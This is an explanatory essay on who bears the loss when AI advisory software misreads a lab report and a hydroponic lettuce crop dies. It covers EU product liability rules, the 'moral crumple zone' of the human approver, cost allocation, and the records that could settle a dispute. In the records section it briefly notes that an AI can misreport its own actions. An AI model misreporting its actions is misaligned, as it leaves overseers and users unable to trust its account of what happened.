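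The directive treats software as a product, even when the customer uses it over the internet, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. Its introductory text, reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, excludes information from what counts as a product. The directive therefore doesn't cover a bad recipe in a grower's manual, but it can cover a program that miscalculates one. A chatbot that repeats the manual's bad recipe is harder to classify.

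But the lettuce company can't use the directive, because only natural persons can claim compensation, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A self-employed grower is a natural person but can't claim for a crop grown only for sale. According to the *EU product liability directive 101 chart*, the directive covers damage to property only if the property is used for personal purposes. *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that this includes property with both private and professional uses.

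The same software fault could thus have different consequences for different people. Someone growing lettuce at home for their own use might have a claim for the dead plants. A worker injured by a malfunctioning acid pump could claim for the injury. The company that lost €50,000 of lettuce would have to rely on its contract and national law.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what happened. In Elish's comparison, the operator shields the technology and its makers from blame as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the force of a crash.

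The hired grower in the lettuce case is at high risk of being blamed for the bad advice. The log shows their name beside "approved", while the misread laboratory report is hard to find in the supplier's software. They may not have chosen the program, and people often can't spot a plausible error on a screen. Calling the program advisory makes the approval look like an independent decision, even if it wasn't one.

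Suppliers can reasonably reply that the grower knows the crop and can look at the roots, which the supplier can't do from an office. The company chose the tool, could have tested it and can stop using it. A supplier also can't insure every customer's harvest for €8,000 a year, particularly when a crop can fail because of a disease, a dirty tank or a worker who left a valve shut.

This reply is convincing when the owner bought the software and an experienced grower could see the whole recipe, but much less so when the grower had no say in the purchase or the screen didn't show the mistake. Telling users to verify everything doesn't solve the problem either, because a farm that paid an agronomist to check every recommendation would have little use for the software.

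The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That may be the grower if a recipe is obviously strange, since questioning it takes only a minute. When a program misreads laboratory reports, it is the supplier, who can fix the fault once for every customer.

Making the supplier pay for such faults needn't cost much if they are rare. If a fault destroyed one €50,000 crop a year among 200 customers, the cost would average €250 per customer, about 3% of the fee. If one customer in ten lost such a crop every year, the average would be €5,000. A buyer could learn something about the software's reliability by asking what the supplier would charge to accept this liability.

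The supplier's worry about paying for unrelated crop failures is still fair, so any such agreement would need a way to tell them apart.

### Records that could settle the dispute

The company and the supplier would need five kinds of record.

| Record | In the lettuce case | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The original laboratory report and the figures the program took from it | Whether the program misread the report |
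| Advice | The exact message, its time and the software version | What the grower was asked to approve |
| Reason | The calculation, with any warnings and alternatives on the screen | Whether the grower could have spotted the mistake |
| Response | Who approved, changed or ignored the advice, and when | Whether anyone on the farm made a decision |
| Outcome | The doser's log, a later solution sample, photographs of the roots and the harvest weight | Whether the ammonium killed the crop |

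The hardest part to prove is usually that the advice caused the loss. Even if everyone agrees that the program misread the report, the supplier can argue that a root disease killed the lettuce. A sealed sample of the nutrient solution would help, as would a laboratory test of the roots before anyone clears the troughs.

A comparison crop would be better still. A farm with a separate tank can try a large recipe change on one trough in fifty before changing the rest. If only that trough dies, the farm has good evidence about the cause and has lost €1,000 instead of €50,000.

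The record of what happened should come from the equipment, because an AI can misreport its own actions. The grower's response should include a reason as well as a tick. If they doubted the advice but approved it because the manager insisted, a one-line note written at the time is much better evidence than the same explanation given after the crop has died.

The farm should keep its own copy of all this. LetsGrow.com may block a customer's account over an unpaid invoice or an expired subscription, and it takes no responsibility for lost data unless a separate agreement provides otherwise. A farm that withheld its fee in protest could therefore lose access to its evidence.

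Under the new product liability rules, courts can order a party to disclose relevant evidence and may presume facts against one that withholds it, according to the compliance guide *EU Product Liability Directive (EU PLD)*. Those rules don't cover commercial crops, so a farm that wants similar access to the supplier's logs should ask for it in the contract before using the system.
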